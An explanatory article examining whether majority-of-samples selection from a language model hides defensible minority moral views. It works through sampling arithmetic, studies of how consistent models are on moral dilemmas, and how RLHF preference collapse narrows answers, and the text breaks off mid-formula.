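# Does choosing the majority of a model's sampled answers suppress minority moral views?

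## What majority-of-samples selection is, and which moral views it could lose

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Each answer is called a sample. In majority-of-samples selection, a system asks the model one question many times, groups the answers that agree, and returns an answer from the largest group. This works well in arithmetic because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while the right answer recurs. But people also ask language models moral questions, and informed people disagree on many of these for reasons that each side can respect. On such questions, the smaller groups of answers may contain positions worth hearing that the person who asked never sees.

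### Why the same question gets different answers

A model handles text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, Anthropic's model, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. An early draw can strongly affect the rest of the answer, since an answer that opens with "Yes" usually goes on to argue for yes.

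Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which p(x) is the model's own probability for token x and t is the temperature:

pₜ(x) = p(x)^(1/t) ÷ Σ p(y)^(1/t)

The sum runs over all the candidates y, so the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 as the first word of an answer. At t = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as t approaches 0 the probability of "Yes" approaches 1. At t = 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at very high temperatures all the candidates become almost equally likely.

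Temperature increases or reduces the differences in probability that a model learned in training, but it never changes the order of the candidates, so it is a crude way to look for rare views. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how closely a model's random outputs follow a known distribution, found that higher temperatures brought the models nearer to the target. With OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, however, the added variety seems to have come largely from outputs outside the valid range. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and on earlier models a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers.

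The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If it is given a moral question, it may continue with a forum reply, a second question or a page of a novel, because all of these follow such questions in its training text. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human rankings of competing answers, or other rewards. The assistant is far more useful, but its answers are usually less varied. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compared Qwen models writing comments on news stories and found that the instruction-tuned versions varied markedly less in meaning than their base versions across the range of temperatures.

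### From arithmetic to free text

Researchers first developed majority voting for problems with one correct answer. The standard approach had been greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and accepts the resulting line of reasoning, including any mistakes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced greedy decoding with a three-step procedure.

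1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer.
2. Draw many samples instead of one. The main experiments used 40 per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Set the reasoning aside, compare only the final answers, and return the one that the most samples reach.

In symbols, with m samples whose final answers are a₁ to aₘ:

returned answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

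The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when sample i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a, and "arg max" means the answer with the most votes. An answer can win without getting more than half of the votes. For example, 12 samples out of 40 are enough if no other answer has more.

Wang and colleagues justify majority voting by hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. In their example, two samples use different steps to calculate that a woman earns $18 from selling eggs, while another makes a mistake in its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was almost the same (74.1%) when each sample's vote was weighted by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length.

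The hypothesis can fail even where a correct answer exists. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when a model's most likely answer to a hard science question is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more certain to be selected. Moral questions raise a different difficulty because they have no agreed answer for the samples to converge on, so a less common answer is not necessarily an error. How often a position appears in the samples measures how readily the model produces it, which is different from how good it is.

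Wang and colleagues limited their method to answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, and suggested that others might extend it to open text given some way to tell whether two answers agree. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, had the model make that judgement. Their system draws several samples, usually eight, joins them into one prompt, and asks the model to select the most consistent response. In one example, no two samples give the same list of names, and the model picks the list whose names recur most often across the others. They tested the method on mathematics, code, summaries of long documents and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether answers are true. On TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L's truthfulness score rose from 62.1 with greedy decoding to 67.7. All of these tasks have a factual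 standard or a reference text to check against. Because the system never counts answers, it doesn't record how many samples agreed with the chosen one or how many groups of matching answers there were, which is a drawback for anyone interested in minority views.

### A dying father and a divorce

Suppose a person writes to a chatbot, "My father is dying and keeps asking after my marriage. May I lie to him about my divorce?" The system behind the chatbot samples twenty answers and sorts them by meaning. The figures below are invented.

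| Advice | Reason given | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to him | The truth would bring him a grief he has no time to work through | 9 |
| Do not lie, but turn the talk elsewhere | Honesty rules out false statements and does not require full disclosure | 7 |
| Tell him | He asked, and he has a claim to a true answer from his own child | 4 |

Each row is a semantic cluster, a group of samples that say the same thing in different words. The largest cluster contains 9 of the 20 samples, so the largest-cluster share is 0.45. Majority-of-samples selection returns one of those nine. The user reads a few kind paragraphs on why a merciful lie is permissible here. The text would have looked the same if all twenty samples had agreed, so the user cannot tell that eleven advised against lying, or that seven of those offered a middle course that might have suited the family better.

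Researchers already apply this kind of reduction to moral cases, though for measurement rather than advice. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reduced the answers of five leading models to one majority verdict per model and scenario. The five verdicts agreed in 79 scenarios and differed in 21, most of which were cases that moral philosophers also consider contested.

### Two meanings of moral pluralism

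How much the eleven discarded samples matter depends on why the samples disagree, and philosophers use "pluralism" for two quite different explanations of such disagreement.

One account concerns whether there is a single ultimate value, as monists hold, or several, as pluralists hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* says that the pluralist's values are "not reducible to each other or to a supervalue". PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism* classes utilitarianism as monist and the ethics of W. D. Ross, who recognised several basic duties, as pluralist. In the divorce example, a utilitarian considers only welfare, so the lie is fine if the father dies comforted and it hurts nobody afterwards. For a follower of Ross, the duty of fidelity conflicts with the duty not to hurt a dying man, and the two can't be converted into a common unit. On this view, someone may be right to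 lie and still give up something of value.

The other account concerns people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly everyone in that tradition assumes that some deep disagreement comes from people reasoning normally under fairly good conditions, not only from prejudice, irrationality or self-interest. The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version, which he called reasonable pluralism. On this account, two thoughtful siblings could discuss the father's question all night, make no mistakes, and still disagree.

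Plural values and reasonable disagreement can each exist without the other. Two utilitarians may disagree about how the lie would affect the father's last weeks, and one person may feel two values conflict. The difference affects what a vote can lose. If values are plural, an answer might omit a consideration that the user should weigh whatever they decide, such as the father's claim to the truth. If reasonable people disagree, an answer might mention every consideration and still omit a verdict that many of them would reach.

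A defensible view is a moral position that informed people hold for reasons others can recognise as reasons, whatever its popularity. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the current vocabulary, uses a different standard. It counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and it allows further restrictions, for example for safety. Unlike a test of popularity alone, the definition used here could include a strict rule against all lying, kept by a small religious community with a long literature behind it, and exclude a widely shared prejudice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, is closer to this definition. It describes the range of views a model should cover as one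 whose relevance or defensibility has been elicited from people or validated, and this range need not specify how common each view is.

### What flattening means under three kinds of pluralism

It is hard to assess the complaint that voting "flattens" moral opinion without knowing what the system was supposed to preserve. Sorensen and colleagues define three possible targets, and how well the twenty samples do depends on which target is used.

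Under Overton pluralism, a response should set out the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) Flattening here means that a view is missing from what the user reads. If the winning sample argues only for the merciful lie, the user misses the other two positions. If it explains all three before leaning towards one, the user loses very little, even though nineteen samples were discarded. Drawing a single sample without a vote would not by itself be an improvement, because a one-sided answer is equally narrow however it was chosen. Including the whole range also risks false balance, where a response gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

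Distributional pluralism asks that the model give each answer about as often as a stated population does. The standard applies to many replies taken together, not to any single reply. Suppose a population and a model's samples both divide over the father's question as in the table, 45%, 35% and 20%. Giving each user one sample would reproduce those proportions across many users. Choosing the most common answer from enough samples would instead give almost every user the advice to lie. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions, would rise from 0 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. This is the clearest harm that majority selection does. Whether the target deserves protection is a separate question, since Sorensen and colleagues note that it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that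 nobody has settled which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

Steerable pluralism requires the model to answer faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. If the user adds "Answer as someone who believes one must never tell a lie," a system that still returns the merciful lie fails this requirement. Voting may even help here because, as Sorensen and colleagues observe, a hard moral question can have just one faithful answer once the user chooses an ethical framework. The vote might then remove samples that drifted from that framework. But if the user names a group of people rather than a doctrine, the vote hides disagreements within the group.

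A system can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. Wu and Bodhwani also caution that a wide spread of samples may reflect unsupported uncertainty, and that a narrow spread is appropriate where the population agrees. This caution applies to any count of answers. They also found that research is spread unevenly across the standards. Only four of the 38 entries in their table of methods and evaluations concern Overton pluralism, the standard most directly relevant to what one person learns from one reply.

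### Three places where a view can disappear

A view may be gone before sampling starts. If post-training has left the advice to tell the father with almost no probability, twenty samples will not contain it and no voting rule can recover it. The extreme form is mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time although several would be acceptable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured something close to this on everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. On a scale where 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 an even spread, repeated samples from GPT-4.1 scored 0.043 and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055. Yet pairs of the four models in the study agreed on an average of only 70.8% of cases, so other verdicts were plainly available, but sampling either of those two models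 again would seldom have produced them. How much a model's answers vary depends on the question and the format. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered healthcare questions ten times per condition, and the median share of a model's most common rating ranged from 63% to 84% depending on the question. A majority vote would discard the remaining ratings, although neighbouring points on a rating scale may express much the same opinion.

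Grouping can lose a view that the samples do contain. The seven samples that advise changing the subject avoid lying, as the four do, and keep the divorce from the father, as the nine do. If the method groups answers that avoid lying, it produces a cluster of eleven, which outnumbers the nine samples that advise a merciful lie. If it groups answers that keep the news from him, it produces a cluster of sixteen, and the system may return either a lie or an evasion as its representative. In both cases, changing the subject is not counted as a separate position.

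The vote removes every answer outside the largest cluster. This is the easiest of the three losses to detect, because anyone who kept the discarded samples can read them. Bad grouping can also be detected by sorting the stored samples again. Finding a view that never appeared in the samples requires comparing them with answers from the base model, another model, or people.

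## Drawing samples and checking whether they disagree

A majority vote can discard only views that appear in the samples, so the first step in checking whether it hides moral disagreement is to measure how much the samples differ. The result may depend on the number of samples and on whether they all come from one wording of the question.

### How many samples to draw

Let p be the share of a view, meaning the fraction of answers in which the model would express it if someone kept asking the same question indefinitely. A single sample misses the view with probability 1 − p. The model remembers nothing from one request to the next, so the samples are independent, and the probability that all N of them miss the view is

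P(missed) = (1 − p)^N

Twenty samples miss a view with a 5% share 36% of the time, and sixty samples miss it about 5% of the time.

| Share of the view | Missed by 8 samples | By 20 | By 60 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 92% | 82% | 55% | 37% |

It takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a view at least once, where p is the view's share of the model's answers. That is about 15 samples for a view with a 20% share, such as the advice to tell the dying father about the divorce, and 300 for a view with a 1% share. A single appearance may be a slip, such as a garbled answer. For a view with a 5% share, a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice takes 93 samples, compared with 59 for at least once.

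By the same arithmetic, if all N samples agree, the other views together could still have a share of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/N) at the 95% confidence level. Eight identical answers are compatible with other views having a combined share of up to 31%, and a hundred with a share of up to 3%. Many published measurements use ten samples or fewer, so they can't rule out other answers even when they show that a model has a favourite.

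### Voting on open-ended questions

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) is the most direct test of whether free-text samples differ enough for a vote to matter. It used 250 prompts in three tiers: 120 open-ended requests with no single correct answer, such as brainstorming and general advice; 80 questions with a known answer that takes prose to express; and 50 mathematics problems with one exact answer. Three small tuned models from different families, each with two or three billion parameters, answered every prompt up to 64 times at temperature 1.0. The researchers then grouped the samples by meaning and returned a central answer from the largest group. They marked the mathematics against the correct results and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the prose from 1 to 10.

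| Model | Mathematics, one sample | Mathematics, vote | Open-ended, one sample | Open-ended, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

These figures are averages over two runs, and each vote column uses whichever number of samples scored best, which slightly overstates the benefit of voting. But the gain in mathematics is real. On a larger set of 200 problems, voting over 32 samples raised the Qwen model's score from 59% to 67.5%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 13 points. On open-ended text, no model gained more than about 0.3 of a point, and on the middle tier, voting made no measurable difference.

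The method may pick badly among varied answers, or the answers may hardly vary. Ahmed and Elafifi tested the first explanation by dropping the grouping step and returning the most central of all the samples, and the scores stayed the same. They tested the second by measuring the share of samples in the largest cluster. Over the 120 open-ended prompts, the median share was 0.97 for the tuned Qwen model and 0.38 for its base model. The answers of a somewhat larger tuned Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, were no more varied. Its median share was 1.00, though on only 20 prompts.

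The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Ahmed and Elafifi say these medians come from eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can only produce shares in steps of one eighth, and no median of such shares rounds to 0.97. A share of 62 out of 64 does, so the tuned model's figure probably comes from the 64-sample run, which would mean the comparison mixes two sample sizes. In a separate check on 40 prompts, with eight samples from each model, the shares were 0.75 for the base model and 1.00 for the tuned one.

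One of the prompts was "Should I buy a horse?" All 64 answers from the tuned model opened with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed. The largest-cluster share was 0.98, so the experiment treated the samples as collapsed. But an answer that dwells on cost gives different advice from one that dwells on the animal's need for daily care. The researchers acknowledge that the share overstates how alike the content is, because they compare whole responses and so group together samples that share a template but differ in substance. Moral answers are especially prone to this. Twenty replies to the question about the divorce might all open with sympathy and the remark that only the user can decide, then stress different duties. A share near 1 would suggest that the vote discarded nothing, even though it discarded some of those duties.

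Raising the temperature looks like an easy way to get more variety. The experiment tried it on the tuned Qwen model, and the result has three parts:

- At temperature 1.0, voting improved on a single sample by 0.22 points.
- At 1.5, voting improved on a single sample by 0.17 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.
- Moving from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the quality of a single sample by 0.81 points.

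Voting at the higher temperature therefore scored 0.64 points below a single sample at the default temperature (0.17 − 0.81). Using the base model to get more variety also led to lower scores. On the 40-prompt set, its single answers averaged 5.53 and its voted answers 6.20, while single answers from the tuned model averaged 7.75.

Ahmed and Elafifi list several confounds. The base model differs from the tuned one in both competence and training, so the comparison cannot isolate which of the two reduces variety. They gave the base model its prompts as raw text to continue, without the chat format, and the scoring model may have given it lower scores for style. They ran the variety comparisons and the temperature test only on the Qwen family, and they tried no other way of increasing variety. The score also measures quality rather than range, so it would not change if a vote replaced a good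 answer defending one position with an equally good answer defending another. They did not choose their prompts for moral disagreement either. The experiment is good evidence that small tuned models repeat themselves on everyday open questions, but only indirect evidence about how any model handles a contested moral question. Ahmed and Elafifi expect the vote to suppress minority answers wherever samples do differ.

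### Models that know a distribution but cannot sample from it

Much larger models show a similar narrowness, so small size is not the whole explanation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and sent the same request 200 times at temperature 1.0. All 200 answers were A. When they reversed the proportions, all 200 were B, so the instruction affected the model's answers, but it gave only the likelier option. When asked to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 and never give 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce an even split. For each of five such targets, at least 98% of the answers were the same.

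The model's internal probabilities show why a higher temperature would not help. For the 70/30 target, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75. Under the temperature formula given earlier, the odds of A against B at temperature t are

odds = e^(14.75/t)

At a temperature of 1, that gives odds of about 2.5 million to one. At 2, the highest temperature OpenAI allows, the odds are still about 1,600 to one. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17.

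Jang and colleagues then turned to real opinions. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model by race, sex, age, education, income and party, ask for that person's answer, and add up the answers over many such personas. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with 100 personas per question. To see how much a persona's answer varied, they also ran 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each. The answer never changed in 57% of the pairs, and in 80% of them a single answer made up more than 90% of the responses.

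Real people who share those six attributes disagree with one another, but the simulated ones do not. This is a problem even though a fixed answer from one persona isn't itself an error, since a real person asked twice will usually say the same thing. The total variation distance between the simulated population and the real survey results averaged 0.46, and drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not reduce it.

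The model was much more accurate when asked, in a single request without personas, what percentage of the public would choose each option. The distance fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were least accurate, they were closer to the survey than the simulated respondents were (0.34 against 0.49). On the artificial targets, asking for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 draws in one reply, reduced the distance to 0.03. However, repeated requests for the list produced nearly the same sequence each time, so the draws are not independent. This suggests that the model composes a list with the right proportions.

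The paper's most useful result for minority moral views is that a model can name a position and estimate how many people hold it even when the position appears in none of its samples. A view's absence from the samples therefore does not show that the model lacks it. However, the model's estimate covers only how popular a position is, not how well anyone can defend it, and nobody can check the estimate's accuracy for a population without survey data.

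The narrowing grew with post-training. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released a copy from each training stage. Its average distance from five artificial targets was 0.236 as a base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected pairs of answers, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Further training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on large amounts of additional code scored 0.168, close to its base model's 0.203, while the version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.540. But all three base models that the team compared with tuned versions failed on the two harder targets.

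Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five tuned models besides GPT-4o. On the 70/30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one answer in 100% of calls and Gemini 3 Flash in 99%, but GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77%, close to what the instruction asked for. On a second set of targets, plain sampling was off by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target, while asking for a list succeeded in all 25. The weakness therefore persists in models much stronger than the small ones, though its size varies by model. The comparison of base and tuned models covers only those with seven or eight billion parameters, because the companies behind the largest models do not release the base versions.

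### Resampling the same dilemma

Neither experiment asked for a moral verdict. Measurements that do ask for one find that models usually repeat themselves.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports the largest test of everyday cases, which put 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole" to four models three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. Drawing only three samples pushes those figures up, because a verdict the model gives 5% of the time has an 86% chance of not appearing. The test's temperature of 0.4 also pushes them up, because it makes rare answers rarer.

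*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives firmer evidence because it sampled 100 answers per case. It tested four models at temperature 0.7 on dilemmas that set many people against few, young against old, or higher status against lower. In 52.4% of the 576 combinations of model and case, all 100 answers were the same. This share ranged from 32.6% for Mistral Large to 63.9% for GPT-4o and, by type of dilemma, from 40.1% for young against old to 70.3% for many against few. By the arithmetic above, 100 identical answers mean the model would make the opposite choice at most about 3% of the time. The answers split in nearly half of the combinations, and in those a majority vote would have discarded the less common answers.

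A similar contrast appears between models on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person to their death would save several others. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave OpenAI models several wordings of the dilemma, with 100 samples for each. On the wordings that described the scenario, the study's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, favoured the push in 43% to 71% of samples. The other models never favoured it under any wording. Majority voting could therefore reduce a nearly even split in the reasoning models' samples to a single verdict, but it would suppress nothing in the other models' samples.

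Nearly all such tests use the programming interface for developers (API), but most people use a chat application. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts both ways to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks, including one built from "Am I the Asshole" posts, repeated answers agreed 2.1 percentage points more often through the API than through the chat applications. The answers users see therefore probably vary slightly more than those in published tests.

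### Rewording the dilemma

Repeating a question word for word tests only one kind of variation. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested another by wording each dilemma five ways while keeping every morally relevant fact and number the same. Nine frontier models acted as automated agents in three situations, each with two defensible courses of action. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. The researchers also varied the stakes across five levels and drew 100 samples at temperature 0.7 for each combination of wording and stakes.

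With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. In that case, someone who sampled a single wording 100 times could have concluded that the model nearly always acts or that it almost never does, depending on the wording. This was the largest shift in the study, not a typical one. The study also covered only three situations, and its models chose an action where a chatbot would give advice. Still, none of the nine models behaved consistently across all three situations. The result also shows that the missed-view formula is limited, because the share p applies to only one wording. If p is close to zero for that wording, drawing more samples of it will not find a view that a paraphrase would bring out immediately.

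Ordinary moral conflicts show smaller effects. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, trivial edits such as a changed location altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same prompt was repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Letting the model reply freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of verdicts altered 55%, though part of that comes from the difficulty of sorting free replies into categories, on which two human readers agreed only 66% of the time. The format of a question can matter more than its wording, and a count of verdicts chosen from a fixed list poorly predicts the advice the same model would write freely.

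The form of the question can produce disagreement that doesn't reflect any moral view. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 20 established dilemmas. The study ran 1.35 million trials at temperature 1. Some trials asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed the same course. A respondent with a settled opinion should say yes to one and no to the other, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to say no to both when its reasoning was switched off. Its bias was −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering no, although Huang could score only part of that model's answers. Most of the bias disappeared with reasoning switched on. Other models had different biases, such as a preference for the option printed first. Pooling a biased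 model's answers to both versions of the question could therefore show similar numbers of votes for and against an action, without either group of votes representing a moral position.

An older method helps to separate these kinds of variation. In 2023, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put each of 1,367 scenarios to 28 models in six question forms and sampled the answers to each form. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and, for two options, 1 bit when the answers split evenly. If the forms have equal weight, the total divides exactly:

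entropy of all answers = average entropy within a form + divergence between forms

Suppose one wording of the question about the dying father yields "lie to him" in 99 samples out of 100, and another yields it in 1 out of 100. The combined answers split evenly, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy within each wording is only 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 comes from the change of wording. A model that split its answers about evenly under each wording would have about the same total, but nearly all of it would come from within each wording. On the 680 scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues designed to be ambiguous, most models of that time were uncertain, but several commercial ones, including GPT-4, already had clear preferences and tended to agree with one another.

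Sensitivity to wording can help reveal missing views, though Libert and colleagues treat it as a fault, and for an agent in charge of a chemical plant it plainly is one. Jang and colleagues reran their survey simulation, randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona's description from call to call. The distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with no additional calls, whereas changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases barely reduced it. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those in the real surveys, so the added variety was not just noise. Paraphrasing also made free-text answers considerably more varied on average across five open-ended survey questions and four small models, while changes to spacing and punctuation did not.

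It follows that a fixed budget of samples goes further when it covers several wordings. If a view has share p_z under wording z, and each wording gets n_z samples, then

P(missed) = Π (1 − p_z)^(n_z)

where Π means that the terms for all the wordings are multiplied together. Take a view that never appears under five wordings and has a 60% share under a sixth. Sixty samples of any of the first five will never find it. Ten samples of each of the six will miss it only about once in 10,000 tries. Whatever the shares are, spreading the samples evenly does at least as well as the simple formula would predict from the average share.

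A verdict that appears under only one wording still needs checking because it may be an artefact of the kind Huang found. To avoid such artefacts, he removed the answer options, let the model state its decision in its own words, and had a second model record which course it chose. Two recording models from different families both found a definite choice in 97.5% of 23,035 such replies. The choices also agreed well with numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, which involve no yes or no. Free text takes longer to process than yes or no answers, but it includes the reasons a reader needs to judge whether a rare answer is a defensible view or a mistake.

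## How training narrows the answers before any vote

When a tester draws twenty nearly identical answers to the question about the dying father, the vote discards nothing, but the tester still has to find out why the answers agree. Post-training may have made other answers too rare to appear. It can do this through the goal it optimises, the preferences of the people who rate answers, or the way developers combine their ratings. One newer method also trains the model on the results of its own votes.

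### Preference collapse

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. Train the base model on example answers. The result is the reference model.
2. Show raters pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. From their choices, fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer y a score r(y). It sets the scores so that the share of raters who prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂).
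3. Adjust the reference model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving away from where it started.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show why the third step needs a penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that only maximises its average score will give the first answer every time. The usual objective is therefore to maximise

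Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

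π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, it is easier to work in odds:

new odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model advises the merciful lie in 80% of samples and the truth in 20%, and raters prefer the lie by 70 to 30. The odds in favor of the lie are then 4 to 1 for the reference model and about 2.33 to 1 for the raters.

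| β | New odds for the lie | Share advising the lie | Share advising the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 21.8 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | about 19,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Even at β = 1, the trained model is more one-sided than either the reference model or the raters, because the formula multiplies their leanings. At β = 0.1, a tester would need about 57,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer that advises telling the truth.

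A strong penalty has risks too. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the case where the reference model already favours one answer overwhelmingly. If it favours the lie by 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer the truth, the trained model still advises the lie in 97.7% of samples at β = 1. A majority vote would return the position most raters rejected, although the imbalance existed before the vote.

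To check whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains much of this imbalance, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with each added token. This makes the result weaker evidence about opinions, since one exact wording can be a thousand times more likely than another even when the two positions are about equally common across all their possible wordings.

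### Preference matching and the responses to it

Xiao and colleagues' correction, preference matching, aims to make the model's answers divide as the raters did. They asked what penalty would produce that result, wrote the condition as a differential equation, and solved it. The solution replaces the KL penalty with −log π(y), which rewards the model for spreading its answers:

maximise Σ π(y) [r(y) − log π(y)], which gives π(y) = e^r(y) ÷ Σ e^r(y′)

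Because the reference model no longer affects the result, raters who split 70 to 30 produce a model that splits 70 to 30. Matching the raters' split is recommended only for questions with no single correct answer.

The reference model also kept the text readable. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible answers scores nonsense unreliably. With pure preference matching, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new rule only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This version reduced the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 would be a perfect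 match. The average Llama-2-7B answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254. Because of the restriction, the new rule does not help preserve minority views in answers that are very unlikely under the reference model.

Later papers differ on what causes preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, presents it as the result of training without a KL penalty. This covers the 51% case but omits Xiao and colleagues' more troubling claim that the penalty itself passes on the reference model's bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and a KL penalty only resists that pressure. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes earn less. By contrast, *Adversarial Training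 for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is compatible with the table above, since a probability of 0.005% is above zero even though a user will almost never see the answer.

Raheja and Pochhi also report a limit that applies to preference matching. When raters belong to distinct groups, researchers cannot identify those groups from comparisons of two answers at a time and would need rankings of three or more. A 70/30 split could come from two communities with firm and opposite convictions or from a single population of people who waver between the two answers, and the reward model would learn the same scores in either case. Preference matching could therefore reproduce the proportions without representing either community's outlook as a whole.

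### Raters prefer familiar text

So far the raters have judged answers on merit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text simply because it is familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias and attribute to well-established findings in cognitive psychology. (The title refers to their remedy, which asks a model for several answers with a probability for each.) Analytics Vidhya, a data science site, gives their model of the bias as

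r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's merit and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity, measured by how likely the reference model finds the text. Putting this score into the RLHF formula gives

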